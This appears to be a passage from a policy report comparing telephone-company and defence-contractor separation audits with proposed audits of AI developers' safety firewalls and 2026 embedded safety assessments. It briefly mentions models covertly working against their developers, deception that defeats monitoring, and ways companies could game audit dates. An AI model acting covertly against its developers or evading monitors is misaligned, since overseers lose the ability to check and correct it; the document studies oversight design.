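The FCC took more than two years to act on Verizon's first report. In September 2003 it proposed a fine of $283,800, the first to result from a section 272 audit. The FCC (2003) said the audit had revealed "numerous instances" in which Verizon apparently did not comply with the requirements. The fine concerned how Verizon had accounted for transactions between its New York local company and its long-distance affiliates.

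By then, Verizon no longer had to keep the businesses separate in New York. The requirement lasted three years unless the FCC extended it, and it lapsed there on 23 December 2002. In *Joint Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein, Concurring* (2003), the two FCC commissioners supported the fine but called the order of events "backwards". They complained that the FCC had let the requirement lapse without considering the audit's results or the New York regulator's concern that ending it then was too soon.

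The case ended in July 2004 with a settlement that also covered a second, similar investigation. According to the FCC's order, *Verizon Telephone Companies, Inc* (2004), Verizon agreed to pay $300,000 and to change, among other things, how it valued certain services for its affiliates, how it posted the terms of their contracts online and how it trained its employees. In return, the FCC ended both investigations and cancelled the proposed fine. The audit therefore led to changes at the company, but not to a final ruling that Verizon had broken the rules.

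### BellSouth's third company

The audit of BellSouth, a Bell company in the American South, shows more clearly how a finding can lead to a penalty. FCC rules barred the local company and any other BellSouth company from operating, installing or maintaining the long-distance affiliate's equipment. But a third company that BellSouth had set up, BellSouth Carrier Professional Services (BCPS), did some of this work.

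PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the year to 23 May 2003. It reported that BCPS had provided about $44 million of services to the long-distance affiliate, and that management confirmed these included the restricted kinds of work. The auditor set out the relevant rules beside these facts. In the report, BellSouth replied that BCPS was completely separate from the local company and had never worked for it, and that the arrangement was therefore equivalent to one long-distance affiliate helping another.

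The $44 million included management and supervision of suppliers as well as the prohibited work. When FCC enforcement staff asked for more information, BellSouth said the prohibited work accounted for about $4.4 million. It also conceded that the arrangement had continued after the audit period. In comments on the published report, AT&T urged the FCC to take enforcement action.

In March 2004 the FCC's enforcement staff proposed fining BellSouth $75,000 (*BellSouth Telecommunications, Inc. Apparent Liability for Forfeiture*, 2004). They rejected the argument that the company had satisfied the "spirit" of the rule. BellSouth had asked the FCC in the 1990s to allow this kind of arrangement, and the FCC had refused because it would create a loophole. The FCC had also wanted a flat prohibition so that it would not have to police subtle distinctions.

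BellSouth's position had some merit, however. A week before the fine, the FCC had abolished the prohibition for the future because it had decided the rule was not needed to prevent discrimination or cost-shifting between the companies. The staff took this into account when they set the fine, which was less than 2% of the value of the prohibited work.

Because the rule was strict, the auditor only had to establish who did the work, and the FCC did not have to prove that anyone had suffered harm. But the rule also prohibited arrangements that may have been harmless. A rule that no employee of an AI developer's affiliate may maintain the safety team's computers would be just as easy to check, but it might also prevent some sensible sharing of engineers.

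The auditors examined BCPS because BellSouth itself, which believed that the company complied, asked for procedures covering it. If an AI firewall covers only one affiliate, the developer could pass every test while a third company under the same owner runs jobs on the safety team's accelerators. An audit should therefore start by listing every company in the group that supplies or receives staff, models or computing.

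### Defence contractors with foreign owners

The American rules for foreign-owned defence contractors address a problem closer to that of a safety laboratory inside a commercial group, because they have to protect a company's sensitive work from the company's own parent. According to the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, the government considers a contractor to be under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct the contractor's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its performance of certain contracts. The government does not have to show that the foreign interest has misused this power.

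The current rules are in section 117.11 of title 32 of the federal regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), formerly the Defense Security Service (DSS), applies them to most contractors. Depending on how much control the foreign owner has, the agency may accept a board resolution or require a stronger agreement. Under the strictest agreements, the owner hands most of its voting rights to approved American citizens. Under less strict ones, the owner keeps a seat on the board, but the company must add outside directors with no previous ties to the owner. A board committee called the Government Security Committee then oversees the separation.

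These contractors usually need several plans and records:

| Plan or record | What it covers | What an inspector can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliated operations plan | Services and people shared with the parent or its other companies, such as payroll or computer support | Whether the government approved each shared service, and whether the safeguards are in use |
| Electronic communications plan | Email, telephone calls and computer networks that link the company to its parent | Message records, network settings and monitoring |
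| Facilities location plan | How close the company's offices are to those of the parent and its other companies | Addresses, floor plans, shared entrances |
| Visit records | Meetings between the company's staff and the parent's | Requests, approvals and reports of each contact |

The affiliated operations plan resembles a list of permitted flows, but it also covers the risk in each one. DSS's *Navigating the Affiliated Operations Plan* (2016) tells companies to survey their internal functions, identify the risk in each shared one, and work out safeguards with the employees concerned. The plan describes all of this, and the committee submits it for government approval through the agency's local representative. The company must then ensure that its staff follow the approved plan. According to DCSA, a company with an older approved agreement on shared services must apply again if it makes a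 substantive change to that agreement.

Such a plan would have required someone to notice that an administrator worked for the affiliate, and to propose a safeguard, before the hypothetical AI developer shared its identity system with the affiliate. The audit procedure described earlier would identify the administrator only after the system was shared.

The committee also sets the rules for electronic contact with the parent, as DSS's *Electronic Communications Plan (ECP)* explains. According to DSS's *Electronic Communications*, a government representative reviews both the communications and the controls on them, and gives an overall evaluation. The purpose is to protect classified information and to stop the parent from using these channels to influence the company improperly. The representative can judge whether a message from the parent was an improper instruction, whereas an AUP auditor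 could report only what the message contained.

The visit rules cover conversations between staff and the parent's representatives. Under the usual agreements, many of these meetings need approval, and the company's security officer keeps the paperwork for inspectors. Inspectors cannot learn from these records what people left out of a contact report or discussed at an unreported dinner. But meeting without the required approval is itself a violation, so an inspector who finds such a meeting in a calendar can establish a violation without knowing what was discussed.

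The committee's chair sends the government a compliance report every year. It describes how the company has met its obligations, any breaches (including accidental ones), and what the company did to prevent repeats. It also covers changes in managers, ownership and security procedures. The agency meets the committee at least once a year to discuss how well the arrangement is working.

There is little public evidence on how well the regime works, partly because companies' reports and inspectors' evaluations are not normally published. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure that its oversight of these contractors was sufficient. The department did not know how many contractors were operating under such protective measures. That criticism predates the current agency and rules, so it may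 no longer apply.

The regime also depends on companies to report their foreign ties. A Department of Defense (2014) rule, since rewritten, set out what the government must do once a contractor reports them. A contractor that conceals a foreign investor could escape the plans and inspections until someone discovers the investor. An AI developer could similarly avoid a check by not disclosing that an executive has a second job at an affiliate.

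### An auditor who also judged

In another audit of SBC, Ernst & Young examined collocation, the practice of letting competitors install equipment in a telephone company's buildings. SBC had to publish a notice within ten days when a building ran out of space. The auditor found "material instances of noncompliance" with this rule, according to the FCC's *SBC Communications Inc. Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2001).

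"Material" is a judgement about seriousness. In an agreed-upon procedures (AUP) engagement, the auditor might instead have reported a count, such as that SBC published 12 of 40 notices late (invented figures). A specialist could do more with the count, but a reader unfamiliar with collocation would learn more from the judgement.

The FCC still had to investigate after receiving the judgement. Its staff wrote to SBC for more information, and the documents SBC sent revealed further potential violations. In January 2001 the staff proposed a fine of $94,500 (FCC, 2002), and in May they found that SBC had broken the rule wilfully and repeatedly. The FCC needed the power to ask further questions with both kinds of report.

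### What AI developers could copy

In the telephone audits, the company paid but officials controlled the procedures. The same arrangement would suit AI developers well. A state attorney general could take the officials' role, and the engagement letter could require the auditor to disclose every meeting with the developer about the findings. This would limit what the developer could gain by pressing for easier tests, although the auditor would still not be fully independent of the company paying it.

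Publishing the procedures for comment before the audit starts would also help. Former employees might know, for instance, that engineers at the affiliate use a shared account, and suggest a test for it. The auditor would still need to keep secret which records and dates it will check.

AT&T and CompTel were valuable readers of the audit reports because they understood the business and stood to gain from exposing favouritism. An AI developer's competitors have less reason to care whether its safety team gets enough accelerators. They might benefit if weak separation were accepted as a precedent, since they could face the same test. Safety researchers, employees and groups such as Not For Private Gain are more likely to read a report closely, but they have less money for lawyers and accountants than AT&T had.

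A developer could adopt the defence regime's requirement to get approval before sharing a service with its affiliate. It could also keep visit records for the few people who decide whether a model is safe to release. Requiring all 300 safety staff to record every conversation with the affiliate would produce thousands of forms, and people would probably stop filling them in properly.

### What the older regimes had that AI developers lack

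A Bell company needed the FCC's permission to enter the long-distance market, and a defence contractor needs a security clearance to do classified work. These requirements gave both strong commercial reasons to accept separation, even if the fines were small. American AI developers generally need no such permission to sell a model. They could publish favourable results from a voluntary agreed-upon procedures (AUP) engagement, but they would lose little by refusing one.

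The older rules also separated things that are easier to define. An auditor can establish who repaired a telephone switch, and classified documents carry markings. Safety work has no clear boundary, as the refusal training example showed.

Regulators could also demand documents. The $4.4 million figure for BellSouth came from the enforcement staff's questions, and nobody could have calculated it from the $44 million in the audit report. If a private auditor finds that an affiliate used 36,000 accelerator-hours of the safety reserve, readers will want to know which project used them and who approved it, but the developer can decline to answer. The engagement letter could require the developer to answer follow-up questions for, say, 60 days after the report, and require the auditor to check the answers against the records.

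The telephone timetable would be much too slow for AI developers. Two years and eight months passed between the end of Verizon's audit period and the proposed fine. A developer that released a major model about every 110 days would release eight or nine in that time. It also could not recall a model's weights once other people had copied them, whereas a telephone company can refund a rival it has overcharged. Auditors would need to test access to unreleased models every month, or before each release, even if they checked contracts and directors' interests only once a year.

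The defence regime is also limited as a model because it mainly keeps information in, whereas an AI firewall must also let warnings out. If a safety researcher finds that a product already on sale can help someone break into computer networks, the affiliate needs to know that day. Waiting for a committee to approve the contact could leave customers exposed, so the rules should let researchers send urgent warnings immediately and require them to record the warnings afterwards.

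## What a report without an opinion cannot establish, and the stronger alternatives

A reader can learn from an agreed-upon procedures (AUP) report that 298 of a developer's 300 safety staff have managers outside the affiliate, but not whether the developer keeps its safety staff separate. Each reader has to decide whether checking managers' names is enough to establish that. An official who has supervised large companies might notice that nobody checked who assigns the staff their daily work, but a customer or journalist could easily miss it.

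The choice of procedures can also favour whatever is easy to check. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can drift, often unintentionally, towards the parts of a company that are easiest to examine instead of those that matter most for risk. Staff lists and account permissions, for example, are much easier to examine than a conversation about a launch date.

### Gaps, age and seriousness

Readers cannot see what the auditor left untested. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses riskier ones, such as internal research models or custom weights in a customer's data centre. Suppose the invented developer keeps a second copy of its unreleased models in the affiliate's data centre, where engineers prepare them for customers, but the procedures cover only the 400 accounts that can open the main store. The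 report could then be entirely correct without revealing that the second copy exists.

This gap is worse than the uncertainty in a random sample, because a reader can calculate what a random sample might have missed. The parties could narrow it by attaching to the report a list of every model store, computing cluster and group company, with each marked as tested or untested. The developer would have to draw up the list honestly, and the auditor would have to check that it was complete.

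Findings can also go out of date. In September, the June reconciliation of accelerator-hours would still be accurate for June, but the developer might have given the affiliate's jobs priority on the safety reserve in August. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside four developers, gives its assessment window at the top, 16 February to 16 March. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions under which a finding lapses. For a firewall, these could include a new owner, a new head of safety or a change in the scheduler's priorities. If the developer had to announce such changes, readers would know when the June finding had lapsed.

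An AUP report also does not rate the seriousness of its findings. The auditor might list three unsigned bonus agreements and one employee of the affiliate who opened an unreleased model. A hurried reader might conclude that the developer's main problem was paperwork, because more of the findings concern it. The auditor cannot say which finding is more serious, but the procedures can include collecting the facts that seriousness depends on, such as how much data the employee's account read and whether safety staff had finished testing the model by then.

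A developer could easily oversell a report with no exceptions. It could run the headline "Independent auditors find safety team fully separate" even if the auditor had tested only managers' names and account permissions, and most people who saw the headline would never read the disclaimer in the report. The engagement letter could require the auditor's consent for any public statement about the findings, or at least allow the auditor to publish a correction.

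### When facts mislead less than an opinion

An opinion that rests on vague criteria can mislead too. Suppose an auditor concludes that the invented developer "maintained appropriate separation in all material respects" in June, when the affiliate's jobs took 5% of the safety reserve but only 0.5% of the cluster. Auditors could disagree about whether that was material, and someone who read only the favourable opinion would not see either figure.

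Outsiders also have trouble checking a judgement when the evidence behind it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, a nonprofit, could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers cannot repeat METR's reasoning, though they may have good reason to trust it.

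A count of exceptions usually reveals less, but publishing it can still do harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the information that can be too commercially sensitive to publish. A developer might therefore object to publishing the 720,000 accelerator-hours in the June reconciliation, but it would have a weaker case against publishing the 5%.

Another argument for simple procedures is that large investigations now depend on AI, whereas comparing two staff lists should give the same answer whoever does it. METR and Redwood Research had so much material on the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, wrote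 afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

These arguments work for questions that facts alone can answer. If an attorney general asks whether commercial pressure shortened a model's testing, a careful judgement based on partly secret evidence would be more useful than ten exact findings about account permissions, which would not help much.

### Safeguards for an AUP report

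The most valuable safeguard is to let someone other than the developer choose the procedures. A regulator could write them, as FCC staff did with others' help, or at least add some of its own. The developer should still have a chance to correct errors, since an outsider may not know, for example, that a job log records hours in a different time zone.

Full publication would include the procedures, the findings, management's explanations and any change to the procedures after work began. Where the developer has a good reason to redact something, the auditor could follow METR's practice of disclosing whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information. METR's November assessment also contains a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In an AUP report, the auditor could state that the developer had removed,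 say, 2 of 14 findings, and name the procedures concerned.

The developer should not be able to predict which dates the auditor will test. If it knows that the auditor will test permissions as they stood on 30 June, an administrator can remove improper ones on 29 June. The auditor could instead wait until the quarter has ended, draw five dates at random and reconstruct the permissions on each from the change history. This works without a surprise visit, provided the developer has kept the history and cannot edit it. Some evaluators of AI models already hide their tests from the company. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

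The auditor should also list what the developer refused to provide. For the invented developer, the list might look like this:

| Auditor's request | Developer's answer | Effect on the findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job logs for April to June | Supplied May and June, and said that April's had expired | The totals cover two months |
| A list of group companies that receive models | Refused as commercially sensitive | The access tests cover only the affiliate named in the contract |
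| Private interviews with 30 randomly chosen safety staff | Allowed 22 | The developer may have kept back the eight with most to say |

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as the rules for financial audits already provide. An AUP auditor cannot draw inferences in the report, and would have to leave out the last cell's speculation about the eight staff, but readers who have the list can draw their own inferences.

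### Examinations, monitors and embedded assessors

An examination makes the auditor, rather than the reader, responsible for gaps. An AUP report is narrow but correct even if the auditor never hears of the second copy in the affiliate's data centre. But an opinion that the affiliate had no access to unreleased models would be wrong if that copy was there, so an auditor giving such an opinion has a strong reason to look for other copies.

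The opinion's value depends on the published criteria the auditor applies. "No account held by the affiliate's staff could open an unreleased model for more than 24 hours" would be a usable criterion, but nobody yet knows whether 24 hours is strict or lax for a developer of this size. A year or two of AUP findings would help the parties set such limits. When they move to an examination, they could ask the auditor to publish the exceptions alongside the opinion, so that readers can still see what the auditor found.

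A standing monitor stays for years, usually under a court order or a settlement, and reports to the court or regulator. The monitor can choose what to examine next and can watch decisions as people make them. An AUP auditor might find in September that the affiliate took 200 reserved accelerators in June, whereas a monitor could sit in the meeting where the affiliate asks for them. Monitors are expensive, and after several years they may grow too close to the people they watch. If California wins its case against OpenAI, the court could in principle appoint one.

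Embedded assessors also work inside the company and see much that is never written down, but they are there by agreement with the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fails on one important point, because a bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot dismiss them.

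### Where an AUP report falls on the AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. The costs in the table are their estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length and typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Requests to the model, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
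| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Compute allocation records, decision records, interviews across several departments | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
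| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

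An AUP report on separation strictly has no level in this scheme, because the levels measure confidence in an auditor's conclusion and an AUP report contains no conclusion. Comparing it with the levels therefore takes some inference. Its evidence would resemble that of AAL-2, since the auditor would inspect compute records and decision files directly instead of relying on the company's statements. Its scope would be closer to AAL-1, because testing one model store and 300 people's managers would provide little evidence about the company as a whole.

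The report would be most useful as evidence for an AAL-2 audit. A lead auditor could take the finding that the affiliate used 36,000 reserved hours, ask which safety tests this delayed, and judge whether the delay mattered. Neither the AUP auditor nor the AAL-2 auditor would reliably catch a developer determined to deceive them.

### What OpenAI's four assessors may examine

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire concern the behaviour of its models. ITPro and thezvi both set out the subject of each assessment:

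| Assessor | Subject | Notable limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI decides which employees the team may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | OpenAI admits that the scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
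| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these subjects includes separation from an affiliate. The blogger thezvi objects more broadly that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could finish its work without learning whether OpenAI Group had supplied the staff the OpenAI Foundation asked for, or whether a partner's engineers had accessed an unreleased model.

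The closest overlap is a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks, which the two organisations intend to hold in early 2027. According to the OpenAI announcement that thezvi quotes, Transluce would receive information on how test results affect decisions to release models. An assessor could use that to trace part of a safety decision, but would still need to know which of the people involved worked for an affiliate or had a commercial job.

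Transluce has been unusually open about the terms of its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit from early December with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The full, unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes over access. A firewall audit could use the same route. However, most of the committee's members also sit on the company's board, so an attorney general would be a better recipient in a dispute about the company's own conduct.

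### Apollo's terms on redaction and staff statements

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team's access covers only agreed claims, named models and set periods, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo would have trouble proving a breach of that promise, because most unfavourable documents at an AI developer also contain some intellectual property, which OpenAI could give as its reason for withholding them.

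Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

If OpenAI declines to attest to an employee's statement that Apollo cannot verify independently, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. For example, if a researcher says a product manager told her to cut a test from two weeks to three days, but no document confirms this and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo could report the refusal but presumably not what the researcher said.

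OpenAI also approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to describe improper pressure from a manager would therefore have good reason not to approach the team. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally.

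The terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio station that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This would be a large gap in a test of separation, because a shared Slack channel is one of the most likely places for an affiliate's manager to ask for a favour. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

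EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project, and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. The article may only describe the limits Apollo had announced in November.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still asking for strict editorial control. One of these people thought Anthropic's position had softened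 by 8 October.

Anthropic and OpenAI dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

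The companies say they worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams at work. That might protect a training method, but an observer would ruin most interviews about commercial pressure. Another was to stop evaluators from working inside two developers at once. This would interfere less with candour but could leave very few qualified evaluators.

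Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, are the most generous so far. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. For the November assessment, however, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which helps explain why so much evidence is missing from it.

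METR's subject is again the safety of Anthropic's own models and practices, and the announced terms do not mention affiliates or large investors. "Safety practices" is a broad enough phrase that if METR's staff happened to notice a cloud company with a stake in Anthropic influencing a release, they could probably write about it. But if METR reported no such influence, readers could not infer that it had looked for any.

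Evaluators can also soften a report when no contract requires it. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face investigation after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the changes removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their judgement calls were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Any assessor whose next visit depends on the developer's goodwill would face the same pressure.

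The time allowed between a finding and its publication is also a point of negotiation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is sensible when the finding is a way to break a model's safeguards, because criminals could use it at once. But most findings about a firewall concern something that has already happened, so a week to check the facts and close any open account should be enough.

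### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Accenture is both Anthropic's evaluator and its business partner, and it does the evaluation through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture may well meet that standard, since it is a huge firm with thousands of other clients. The conflict is more likely to affect particular people. A senior manager who earns a bonus from joint sales with Anthropic would not welcome a harsh report from colleagues at Faculty, and might influence those colleagues' budget or promotions. Accenture could address this with its own firewall between the evaluators and the joint business. The tests for safety staff would work equally well for the evaluators.

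An auditor is more independent if it refuses payment from the company it audits. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Few auditors could afford to work unpaid for long. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company, and at every level they want auditors to disclose their financial ties. Disclosure should cover more than fees, because a developer that might buy its assessor has influence over it that fees would not reveal. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

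### What the accord and state laws ask of auditors

Leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters found that the accord does not specify how to carry out the reviews. Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes it as agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls, and presents its four November agreements as part of meeting the pledge. The signatories therefore have a lot of freedom to decide what to have checked. A company could treat its firewall as a safety control and hire an auditor to test it, but nothing in these descriptions requires it to.

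Illinois's act, SB 315, imposes a firmer duty by requiring an annual audit. AVERI, the auditing organisation that Miles Brundage leads, endorsed the bill, according to MINT Research. The act's stated subjects do not include separation from affiliates, but the audit may cover it indirectly. If Illinois holds developers to the safety plans they publish, as California does, the audit would cover a firewall that a developer wrote into its plan. Few developers are likely to volunteer this, because they would risk penalties for breaking a promise that their competitors had never made.

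In its 2025 form, California's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have set rules for their conduct. Such rules could help with conflicts like Accenture's, but they would not create a duty to audit anything. A developer's promise to keep its safety work separate from an affiliate would therefore remain outside the law unless another statute, a court order or a contract brought it in.
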